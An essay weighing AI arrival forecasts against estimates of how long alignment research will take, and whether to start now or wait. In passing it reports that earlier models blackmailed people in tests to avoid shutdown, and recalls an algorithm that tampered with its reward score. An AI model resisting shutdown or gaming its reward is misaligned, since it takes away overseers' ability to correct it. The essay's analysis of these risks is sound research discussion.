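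It is harder to say whether they should take the others that seriously. Mixing everyone's forecasts makes sense if the forecasters are equally well informed and are forecasting the same thing. The wording effects suggest that a good part of the variation in surveys comes from people answering different questions, or answering carelessly, and that part is weak evidence of when AI will arrive. But Ord's second reason doesn't depend on deferring to anybody, and Kokotajlo's forecast is broad even without mixing in anyone else's.

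Ord also warns against treating a broad distribution as permission to pick a convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

### The case for a narrower one

People who think the evidence is now more conclusive can cite the AI Futures Project's August update. It estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways: from the length of the coding tasks AI can do, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

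A simple version of the method based on speed-up, or "uplift", extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI currently makes programmers at AGI companies twice as fast. He estimates that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every 5 months. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

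This calculation explains why people who trust such trends end up with fairly narrow forecasts. A METR study put the current speed-up at 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. The calculation gives spring 2030 for a speed-up of 1.04 and autumn 2027 for a speed-up of 4. These dates are only two and a half years apart because the calculation assumes exponential growth.

It does this only if the growth continues, which is what a sceptic doubts. The three methods also aren't independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them and ran them through the same model. They admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

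The forecasters themselves adjust their models' results. Halstead got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the model, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar correction before. His team's previous model had a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he chose 2030 because the model might be missing something. He now thinks 2030 looks like the better estimate.

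So the narrower view is mostly about the next few years. Halstead still leaves a 20% chance that even the automated coder takes until after January 2035, with progress at full speed. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance in the next five years, and the different milestones explain only part of his disagreement with Halstead. New evidence may not resolve this disagreement soon. In an exchange on its blog, the AI Futures Project says its forecasters will probably become a little more confident if progress looks fast, but may become less confident if it looks slow, because the probability then spreads over more years.

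### Which years matter for the starting date

If the research takes ten years, a five-year delay changes the outcome only if AI arrives between ten and fifteen years from now. The chance that it arrives next year doesn't affect this decision, because the research would finish too late even if it started now.

Ord forecasts a 10% chance of transformative AI within 3 years, about 20% within 5, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. The table is based on a smooth curve through those points and on the assumptions that the research takes a known time and helps only once it is finished.

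| Time the research takes | Chance of finishing in time, starting now | After a five-year delay | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| 10 years | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| 20 years | 38% | 33% | 5 |
| 30 years | 29% | 26% | 3 |

The delay harms short projects most, because many of the possible arrival dates for advanced AI fall in the early 2030s, when those projects would finish. For a thirty-year project, the relevant dates are in the late 2050s, which people rarely discuss when they argue about timelines.

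People with short timelines would therefore have to judge a long research programme by scenarios they consider unlikely. Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 76% chance that the AI arrives before January 2037, when the second presidential term after the current one ends. A ten-year programme that starts in January 2027 would end that same month, so on his forecast it has about a 24% chance of finishing in time. To decide whether to begin it, he would have to consider only the years after that.

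### Planning for the 10% year

Greg Colbourn proposed treating the year by which there is a 10% chance of AGI as the deadline in *AGI x-risk timelines* in March 2022, and repeated the proposal in *AI Risk timelines* in January 2026. He thinks relying on the median means gambling with everyone's life. In his version of Russell's story, astronomers estimate a 10% chance that an object they have seen is an alien spacecraft heading for Earth. He expects that humanity would then do far more than it is doing about AI.

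In 2022 Colbourn wrote in *AGI x-risk timelines* that there was an increasingly broad consensus on at least a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. A commenter objected that his main evidence, an estimate by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, was for more than 10% within fourteen years, not ten, and that one person's estimate isn't a consensus. Colbourn answered that this might mean 6 or 7% within ten years, which wouldn't much change what he did. That seems reasonable, but it also suggests that 10% isn't an important threshold.

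His rule is useful for answering people who hear "median 2038" and conclude that nothing is due until 2038, but it is less useful for deciding when to start. In the table above, the 10% year for AI that matches top experts is 2027 in Kokotajlo's forecast and about 2029 in Ord's, so by this rule any five-year project is already too late. But on Ord's forecast, such a project still has a 79% chance of finishing in time, and waiting five years would reduce that by 22 points, which is a large loss. Failing to meet a 90% standard is therefore no reason to give up on the project.

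The 10% year can also keep moving later indefinitely. If AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, the date with a 10% chance is always three and a half years away. Similarly, researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of AI that could do every task by 2025, and those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2027.

Ord would instead spread the work over the whole distribution of arrival dates. He recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability would justify, since that is when people will be least prepared. But he also wants some people to do work that takes many years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and on his forecast it has a four-in-five chance of being in time. Ord once decided against writing another book because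 he thought there was no time, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The community as a whole should cover the range of possible arrival dates, but each person doesn't have to divide their own time between 2028 and 2060. Someone who is good at short experiments can work on what would help if AI came in three years, while someone else starts a doctorate. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of their work.

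## How long does alignment research take?

Thousands of researchers have forecast T, the time remaining, but estimates of D, the research duration, are limited to scattered remarks, mostly from people who work on alignment. They disagree about what would count as finishing, and D might be a few months or more than a century depending on the definition.

### What counts as finished

The easiest target is to keep the next model well behaved. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes his team's test for this, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4, from May of that year. Most earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid a shutdown. The team made extra training data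 aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate fell to essentially zero. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of an internal Anthropic document, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". For this target D seems to be a matter of months, although researchers have to meet it again with every new model.

An AI system that can do alignment research itself is a harder target. Leike thinks people can leave the job of working out how to align superintelligence to a model once it is as good at that job as his team and they trust it more than themselves. He believes such a model is in sight because Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code, but he doesn't say how many years away it is.

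Aligning superintelligence is the hardest problem, and Leike calls it unsolved. His team can still read and understand what today's models produce, and many of its methods depend on that. With a superhuman model, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

Some researchers apply an even stricter standard. Before anyone trains the system, they want good reason to expect alignment to succeed. In 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, founded a non-profit called Sequent to look for such reasons. According to Jack Clark's *Import AI 461* (2026), they think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and are unsure whether alignment will be ready by then.

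An easier target usually comes with an earlier deadline. A company needs a trustworthy AI researcher by the time it hands its research over to AI, which could be well before anyone has superintelligence. So replacing a target that takes thirty years of research with one that takes five reduces D by 25 years, but the slack grows by less because T falls too.

A few people think the work is more or less done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn each time. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the new figure assumes no further progress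 on alignment. Leike, his colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reply that nobody has yet seen how well the methods work on systems smarter than people.

Even if Dalrymple is right, people can disagree about whether the research is finished while a 5% chance of extinction remains. Transformer quotes Russell as saying that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what society accepts from nuclear reactors. A millionfold reduction takes about 20 halvings, which would take ten years if researchers could halve the risk every six months, or twenty if each halving took a year. The required standard may also rise while they work. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

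### Goals and estimates from the companies

OpenAI set the best-known deadline in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023. It gave a new team four years to solve "the core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Leike, who worked there at the time. A footnote said the team would also have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem.

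Four years was OpenAI's goal, not a forecast, and the company itself called it incredibly ambitious. The announcement said that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so OpenAI may have based the goal more on the time left than on an estimate of how long the research would take.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. This provides very little evidence about D, because the team stopped in the first year of a project meant to take four. Leike's essay is better evidence, since he was pursuing much the same plan at Anthropic two and a half years after the announcement. By then he thought the automated researcher was close, but the problem it was meant to solve was still open.

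On the day OpenAI announced the deadline, the Metaculus user NMorrison (2023) asked, in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, whether the company would claim success by the end of June 2027. In September 2025, the forecast stood at 1%. The team no longer existed by then, so the forecast partly reflects OpenAI's situation as well as the difficulty of the problem.

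In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei gave a rough estimate for one part of alignment research, interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reliably show a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this goal within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035) "on its current trajectory".

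Amodei also thought that his "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the scan would come three to nine years later. But he only thought those arrival dates were possible, while he would bet on his estimate for the scan, so he wasn't predicting that interpretability would come too late. He also thought that partial progress would help. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is a lower standard than the scan.

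The results Amodei described are still far from his MRI. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts, which they call features, in a medium-sized model, but they believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3% of the total. As Amodei's comparison implies, a scan would also only diagnose problems, and researchers would still have to fix them. His 5 to 10 years is therefore a minimum for the whole job if alignment requires this kind of scan. If other methods are enough, his estimate may have little to do with D.

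Forecasts on two more Metaculus questions show how much the definition of "finished" matters. In November 2025, the 212 forecasters on *Will the control problem be solved* gave a median chance of 1% that someone would solve it before "weak" AGI arrives. The forecast was this low even though, as Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains, the question also covers approaches other than alignment, such as restricting what an AI system can do. Another question, which had only 35 forecasters, asked what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 would consider the techniques of the day sufficient, and the forecast was about 41%. The two forecasts are compatible if many experts come to regard the methods as good enough without regarding the problem as solved.

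### Why it might take a century

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, has suggested that the research could take much longer. In the discussion of his post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he wrote that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require solving several hard philosophical problems. Even if AGI is a century or more away, he thought, solving them may well take that long. He thought it would be "pretty hopeless" to start only when there was a clear ten-year warning.

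One such problem, described on Metaculus, is how to make ethical decisions in a universe that may well be infinite. Human ethics rests mostly on intuitions about finite situations, and people don't know how to apply them to infinite ones. An AI system that could shape the distant future would have to act on some answer, and a mistake might be permanent.

Wei Dai was talking about the safest approaches, so it is a stretch to read this as an estimate that alignment takes a century. He wanted people to look for other approaches that might be just as safe without the philosophy. If an AI system reliably did what people asked and let them correct it, they could leave infinite ethics for later, as they always have. Whether this is good enough is still unsettled, and Forethought has interviewed Wei Dai about whether people must understand how philosophical reasoning works before they can trust AI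 with the most important questions about the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to pin down. Yudkowsky's remark that eighty years would leave reasonable time to get started on the basic theory suggests that he has decades in mind, but it isn't an estimate. In Wei Dai's thread, one commenter put alignment in the same broad category as inventing general relativity or proving the Poincaré conjecture, and another called this the most common view among people at MIRI. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity, in 1907, to the final equations. Poincaré posed his question in 1904, and Grigori Perelman published the proof almost a century later. So two examples from the same category differ by a factor of about twelve. (The commenter chose them to illustrate that extra people don't help much, which could be true of both a short problem and a long one.)

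### What mathematics suggests

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. It suggests that insiders' estimates of D are too short, but not by how much. If interpretability is expected to take ten more years and overruns by half, it will take fifteen, and on Ord's forecast its chance of being finished in time falls from 57% to 45%. The usual remedy is to ignore the plan and look up how long similar projects took, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so forecasters have to decide which projects are similar.

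One possible comparison is mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. Many were still open, and leaving those out would make mathematics look faster than it is, so the analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research for including patients who are still alive when a study ends. The result fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after someone posed them, and about a quarter after 234.

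On that curve, a conjecture that is open today has about a 7% chance of being resolved in the next 12 years and a 26% chance in the next 50. These odds don't depend on how long mathematicians have already worked on it, so the years spent on alignment since 2014 wouldn't improve its odds. If alignment behaved like one of these conjectures and AI arrived on Ord's schedule, the research would have roughly a one-in-six chance of finishing first.

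Bergal warns about several biases. Old conjectures may be more likely to be famous if they were solved, which would make the typical wait for a solution look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the wait look too long. I would give the second bias more weight when comparing conjectures with ordinary research problems, but alignment may itself be one of the hard problems.

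The historical record may also be a poor guide to future mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns certain formulas that move points around. According to the conjecture, such a formula never sends two different points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. The conjecture stood for almost 90 years, until the mathematician Levent Alpöge refuted it in July 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Fable (The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

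D has not necessarily shrunk to the same extent. Anyone with enough algebra can check that the determinant is −2 and that the three points land on the same point. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a superintelligent system is aligned, and OpenAI's standard of convincing the research community takes much longer to meet.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Another approach is to admit that we don't know how difficult the problem is and work out what follows. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that a problem takes a certain amount of work to solve and that doing less achieves nothing. He also assumed that people don't know this amount even to within a factor of ten, which means roughly that they don't think any tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

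Someone this ignorant has no reason to think that the answer is between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work rather than between 10,000 and 20,000. So Cotton-Barratt spread the probability evenly over doublings. Let x be the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough and y the largest that could plausibly be necessary. The chance that z units of work, somewhere between the two, will be enough is then

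chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose alignment could plausibly take anything from 1,000 to 4,096,000 researcher-years. That range spans 12 doublings, so before the work begins, each doubling has a one-in-twelve chance of bringing success. After 4,000 researcher-years without success, researchers have used up two doublings, and each of the remaining ten has a one-in-ten chance.

Converting this into years requires knowing how fast people are working. At a steady 1,000 researcher-years per year, the total reaches 8,000 after 4 years, 16,000 after 12 and 32,000 after 28. The chance of success at those points is 10%, 20% and 30%, and it takes 124 years to reach 50%. If the field instead grows fast enough to double its total work every three years, the chance of success reaches 50% after 15 years. The same uncertainty about difficulty can therefore give a D of about a decade or more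 than a century, depending on how fast the field grows (and on whether extra researchers are as useful as the first ones).

The upper limit is also a guess, since people who say they have no idea how hard a problem is are unlikely to know its maximum difficulty. If alignment could need at most 128,000 researcher-years, there are five doublings left, and each has a 20% chance of being the one in which the problem is solved. If the limit is four billion, there are about twenty left, with a 5% chance each.

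Cotton-Barratt described some cases where the rule fails. If a project has an unpredictable part and also a long, predictable one, such as a fixed programme of tests, it will take at least as long as the predictable part, however quickly the rest goes. If the problem may be impossible, the chance of success has to be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists. And if one piece contains nearly all the difficulty, quick progress on the other pieces is a poor guide to how much work is left.

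The last case may describe alignment. Leike's team made fast progress on current models, but it spent much of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge and made almost no progress on them. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that reasoning didn't help much on the tasks his team could grade. That would be a flaw in the experiment rather than a sign that the problem is hard.

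Cotton-Barratt's simple rule treats every failure as evidence of difficulty. In the economic model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), a failure might also mean that the approach was bad. A person who can't tell which may do best to alternate between new approaches and the ones they already have. A disappointing year should therefore raise the estimate of D somewhat, but by less if researchers have tried only one or two ideas.

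### The two estimates side by side

The research is already under way, so only the rest of D matters now. The table compares the figures above with Ord's forecast for T, again assuming that the research helps only once it is finished.

| Estimate | What has to be finished | Years still needed, from 2026 | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso, early 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | None | 100% |
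| OpenAI's goal of 2023, if a team started again now | Aligning superintelligence | 4 | About 85% |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability as reliable as an MRI | 4 to 9 | About 85% to 60% |
| Bergal's conjectures | A famous conjecture | Half take over 117 | About 16% |
| Wei Dai | The philosophy behind the safest approaches | 100 or more | 10% or less |

The forecast for T is the same in every row, so the entire range from 10% to 100% is due to differences in D. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they describe different jobs. But someone who has chosen a target and is still unsure how long it will take does have to average over the durations they consider possible.

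Suppose someone thinks the research needs 5, 12 or 100 more years, each equally likely. On Ord's forecast, the chance of finishing in time is about 80%, 50% or 10% respectively, so the overall chance is (80 + 50 + 10) / 3, or about 47%.

This near-even chance depends heavily on the weights, which I made equal only because I had no better idea. If the person gives the durations weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance rises to 64%. If they reverse those weights, it falls to 29%. If they keep the weights equal but add a fourth case for Garriga-Alonso's view that no more research is necessary, it becomes 60%.

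The forecast for T matters as well. Interpolating Kokotajlo's forecast in Forethought's essay puts the chance of finishing in time at roughly 43% for 5 years of research, 22% for 12 and a few percent at most for 100. These average a little over 20%, about 25 percentage points lower than with Ord's forecast. Increasing the research time from 5 years to 100 lowers the chance by 70 points on Ord's forecast, and there is far less data for choosing between those research times than between the forecasts.

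Cotton-Barratt's rule leads to similar disagreement. In the example with ten doublings left, if AI arrives on Ord's schedule, a field that works at a steady rate has about a 25% chance of finishing first. If the field's total work doubles every three years, the chance is about 53%.

If the three durations are equally likely, pausing the remaining work for five years lowers the chance of finishing in time from 47% to about 36%. Roughly eight of those eleven percentage points come from the case where the research needs only five more years, and almost none come from the 100-year case.

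This makes it harder to use Wei Dai's estimate of a century as a reason to hurry. On Ord's forecast, delaying a hundred-year project by five years lowers its chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point. But Wei Dai was answering Robin Hanson, who thought AGI was a long way off. If AI is 110 years away, give or take 10, the same delay lowers the chance from 84% to 69%. The estimate is therefore a good answer to people who think there is plenty of time. For people who expect AI within a few decades, it supports starting now only if unfinished philosophy would still be useful.

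## Is it better to wait until we know what the AI systems look like?

The calculations so far have mostly treated a year of research as equally useful whenever people do it. Many critics of an early start reject that assumption. They expect researchers to waste most of their effort until they know what dangerous AI will look like, and think the same effort would achieve much more later. Someone can believe this and still think alignment is hard and important.

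### Nearsightedness

Ord set out this worry in his 2014 essay, although he wanted more work on risks to humanity's survival. He wrote that people are nearsighted about time. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help.

He imagined a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI wasn't the biggest risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but by starting early she had left more to luck than if she had done the work later.

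In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He didn't derive the figure, but a few ordinary doubts are enough to produce one that low. Suppose a project at the time had a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking the right approach, and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would have done, and that later tools would halve the work. The project would then be worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%, of the same project done later by someone who has the tools and knows what to work on.

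This sum assumes that a wrong guess teaches nobody anything. If early mistakes steer later researchers away from bad approaches, the discount is smaller.

### Mars and the punch cards

In 2015, Andrew Ng was building AI systems at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter in an interview, *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might become serious problems in hundreds of years.

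Russell's reply about the asteroid, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), treats Ng's objection as a claim about how far away the danger is. But Ng had also said of evil AI that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. If Ng was right, anyone studying the safety of 2015's algorithms was probably studying the wrong ones.

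The asteroid comparison doesn't address this part of Ng's argument, because engineers facing an asteroid would know how to start. They would measure its orbit and work out how hard they had to push. Ng denied that alignment researchers had any comparable work to start on. Yann LeCun, a senior AI researcher at Meta, made a similar objection in 2024. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he thought it made little sense to rush to control superhuman systems before people had at least some idea of how to build a machine cleverer than a cat.

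The comparison with Turing and his locked box of punch cards applies the same objection to a problem that did arise. In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander pointed to problems that affect whole classes of minds. He also thought critics had mistaken the proposal for a plan to write an artificial conscience in 2015 and load it into an AI in 2075, when he only wanted the groundwork done early.

He compared this to space travel. Suppose people learn to build ships that travel near the speed of light in 2100, and Earth's survival depends on faster-than-light ships by 2120. They would be glad that somebody had already worked out relativity, because otherwise they would have to spend half of those twenty years on basic physics.

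This example shows that early theory can be useful, but physicists developed relativity to understand light, motion and gravity, and would have done so even if nobody had ever wanted a starship. It therefore also illustrates Ord's worry that other people would do the work anyway. Alexander would answer that the alignment problems he lists aren't obvious even to people with some knowledge of the field, so nobody should count on them being solved in the course of other work.

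Turing had already produced something more durable than advice about punch cards when he proved in 1936 that, in effect, no program can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. It follows that no virus scanner can classify every possible program correctly, which is as true of today's computers as of those in 1945. But Turing wasn't trying to stop hackers, and security engineers can learn from his proof what is impossible, but not how to protect anything. Early work on broad classes of minds may have the same strengths and weaknesses.

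There are few historical cases to check this against. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* investigated 20 leads in search of people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without feedback, experience of similar problems or wider scientific concern. It found no clear example and six possible ones, including, according to AI Impacts, work on codes that quantum computers couldn't break. The search took only 10 to 20 hours and counted attempts rather than failures, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

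The best case they knew of was the physicist Leó Szilárd. AI Impacts says he patented the nuclear chain reaction, foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, and got the British War Office to agree by 1936 to keep the patent secret. Nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms split, so he understood the general mechanism without knowing which material would make it work. This is close to what Alexander hopes for, although Szilárd was only a few years ahead of the bomb project, not several decades.

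### Waiting for concrete systems

Robin Hanson has argued for a longer wait than almost anyone else. He grants that AI will at some point deserve a good deal of effort, as anything that becomes a large part of the world does. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said it was probably too early, because people will know more later and any resources they save now will have grown. In his view, spending those resources early requires a special reason, such as a choice that people can make only now.

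In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, June 2022), he added that the key to controlling past systems has usually been knowing in detail how they do concrete tasks. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will soon notice and replace it.

An AI that ran a whole company or army could do a lot of damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But people already know that managers and generals can stage coups, and Hanson thinks the usual defences mostly work. Owners want to keep control of what they own, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. In August 2017 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that firms and nations are already smarter and more powerful than most individuals, and that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control.

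He is equally doubtful about training a field of researchers in advance. In the AI Impacts interview, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war. He said that a field is worth building only if the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it, and that the project is crazy if the two differ by a factor of ten.

By Hanson's test, the answer depends heavily on the forecast. He expected AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several. If a field takes fifteen years to build, a century is almost seven times as long as needed, and three centuries is twenty times as long. Ord's 2014 estimate of 25 to 35 years is only about twice as long as needed, so someone with his timeline could accept Hanson's test and still start building the field now.

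Alexander's main reply to people who want to wait for concrete systems is that the systems they can see may mislead them. He writes that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve a defence against heroin but never did, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. The kind of brain that works well in a rat became dangerous in humans once they could make the drug.

He expects something similar with goals. If somebody tells a human-level AI to make peace, its best plan may be to become Secretary-General of the United Nations and negotiate skillfully. If it later had a few thousand nuclear weapons, it would choose a different plan, and people who had watched it negotiate would have no reason to expect the change.

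He says that dog-level AI won't learn to tamper with its reward, but earlier in the same essay he recalls an evolutionary algorithm, far less capable than any dog, whose code did so by setting its score absurdly high, though he couldn't find the source. So at least some of the problems can appear in weak systems, and Hanson is right that people learn from having them. But we can't tell from a weak system whether a fix that works on it will also work on a system that nobody can switch off.

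### Does only a fast takeoff justify a large effort now?

Hanson does accept one argument for hurrying, which is the possibility of a "foom". On Overcoming Bias, he describes this as a small team's AI improving so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law and competition can't restrain such a system, so its safety depends more on how people designed it beforehand. The only other motive he could find was a wish for the present generation to tightly control all future ones, which he considered very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

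Hanson's doubts about foom come from the history of innovation, which he thinks consists mostly of small advances. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the largest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. AI Impacts asked him what this means for timing. If AI is on average 200 years away and depends on one breakthrough that could come at any moment, there is a half-percent chance of it next year, which he admits would be a good reason to do something. If AI depends on many small advances, it will take about 200 years, "10% less or 10% more".

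The earlier model, in which AI arrives after a fixed number of steps, can reproduce his figure. If there are 100 steps that take an average of two years each, the expected total is 200 years, with a standard deviation of 200/√100, or 20 years. There is then practically no chance of AI in the first century, so alignment researchers could safely wait several decades.

However, smooth progress makes the arrival predictable only if we know how many steps are left. Hanson said that experienced AI researchers were the best guide to this, and in 2019 he would have been very surprised to meet one who thought AI was almost there. By April 2025, Amodei thought it might be a year or two away. Amodei may be wrong, but Hanson can no longer appeal to a consensus among researchers that AI isn't close.

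Alexander offers a reason why the last stretch might be quick even if the earlier ones were slow. He imagines that having 200 eyes lets a species dominate the world, while having 199 is no better than having two. Evolving the first eye is hard and adding 199 more is easy, but natural selection wouldn't favor the steps between two and 200. He thinks intelligence could be similar. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins lived some fifty million years ago and was probably not much smarter than a rat, so perhaps its brain already had most of what human intelligence needed. In that case, building an AI as smart as a rat might require most of the discoveries needed for one far smarter than people, and developers could get the rest of the way by adding computing power.

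If he is right, researchers with a rat-level AI would have very little time. But they would also have most of the design, which is what people who want to wait are hoping for. The argument is therefore more worrying for someone who plans to wait for human-level AI than for someone who plans to start when AI reaches rat level.

### Reasons for urgency without a fast takeoff

Not everyone who doubts foom favours waiting. The Alignment Newsletter summarises four AI Impacts conversations with researchers who expected the alignment problem to be solved "by default". They thought sudden jumps in AI were relatively unlikely, and were more optimistic about solving the problem later than the usual arguments suggest. One of them, the newsletter's author, was evidently already working on it.

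Wei Dai wrote *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* in reply to Hanson's 2017 post. He gave four reasons that don't require one AI to take over the world:

1. If AIs become far more capable than people, property rights probably won't protect people.
2. Alignment puts an extra constraint on the design, and it will probably be expensive. If the first human-level AIs are unaligned, aligned ones may be unable to catch up.
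3. AIs may take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but quick for people.
4. By the time everyone can see that alignment is difficult, superintelligent AI may be close. It could change what people believe and value through very effective propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments, and Wei Dai didn't know how he would protect his mind without an equally capable AI on his side.

The point about property rights concerns what people stand to lose, so it doesn't settle when they should begin alignment research. Someone who expects to lose their property in 2150 can accept the point and still wait. Hanson had the same complaint about an argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He told AI Impacts that the argument might show the consequences would be especially bad, but not that people had to act far ahead of time.

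The other three do affect the timing. If aligned AIs can't catch up, the methods have to be ready when companies deploy the first human-level systems, which may be years before anything goes visibly wrong. And if AIs think a hundred times as fast as people, a change that takes them fifty years of experience happens in six calendar months, which could be too little time for people to respond even if they watched the whole process.

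One commenter objected to the second reason, arguing that developers will make control part of the design from the beginning because an uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone. This seems right for faults that customers notice, such as a taxi that never comes. But developers have much less incentive to find faults that stay hidden until the system is powerful.

Hanson replied that even if things change fast, waiting still makes sense if there is enough warning and people can move resources to the problem quickly. Whether anyone will get such a warning is a separate dispute. Hanson also said that AGI wasn't remotely close. Wei Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and 35% within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them.

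So a lot of the disagreement about waiting was about the forecast. If Hanson had accepted Christiano's figures, he would have had to explain how people could do all the work in perhaps a decade. Accepting Hanson's figures would have left Wei Dai with his view that the philosophy might take a century.

Hanson and Alexander were also closer on what to do than their argument suggests. Hanson wanted a few people to track the problem and tell everyone else if it was getting near. Alexander wanted people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI to do armchair work on it, but didn't want to devote all of civilisation's resources to it. Slate Star Codex notes that Russell's book ends its chapter on the debate with a joke about this, in which the sceptics think a couple of bright people should work on the preliminaries but nobody should panic, while the believers think nobody should panic but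 a couple of bright people should work on the preliminaries.

### What Ord wanted people to do first

Ord thought people should do different kinds of work at different times, rather than all waiting because of nearsightedness. He thought three kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them.

Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. If people are training the wrong specialists, finding out in the first year saves much more than finding out in the twentieth. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree, political influence or a more stable organisation. Growth means doing work now that brings in more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, but Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that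 a movement may change its values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

These investments suffer less from nearsightedness because they are flexible. Someone who has studied mathematics or saved money can switch to another problem if the first one turns out to be unimportant. Ord suggested in 2014 that people do more of these kinds of work over the next decade and focus more on specific risks in the decades after that. The best career advice might change accordingly, from recruiting and setting the course, to building flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

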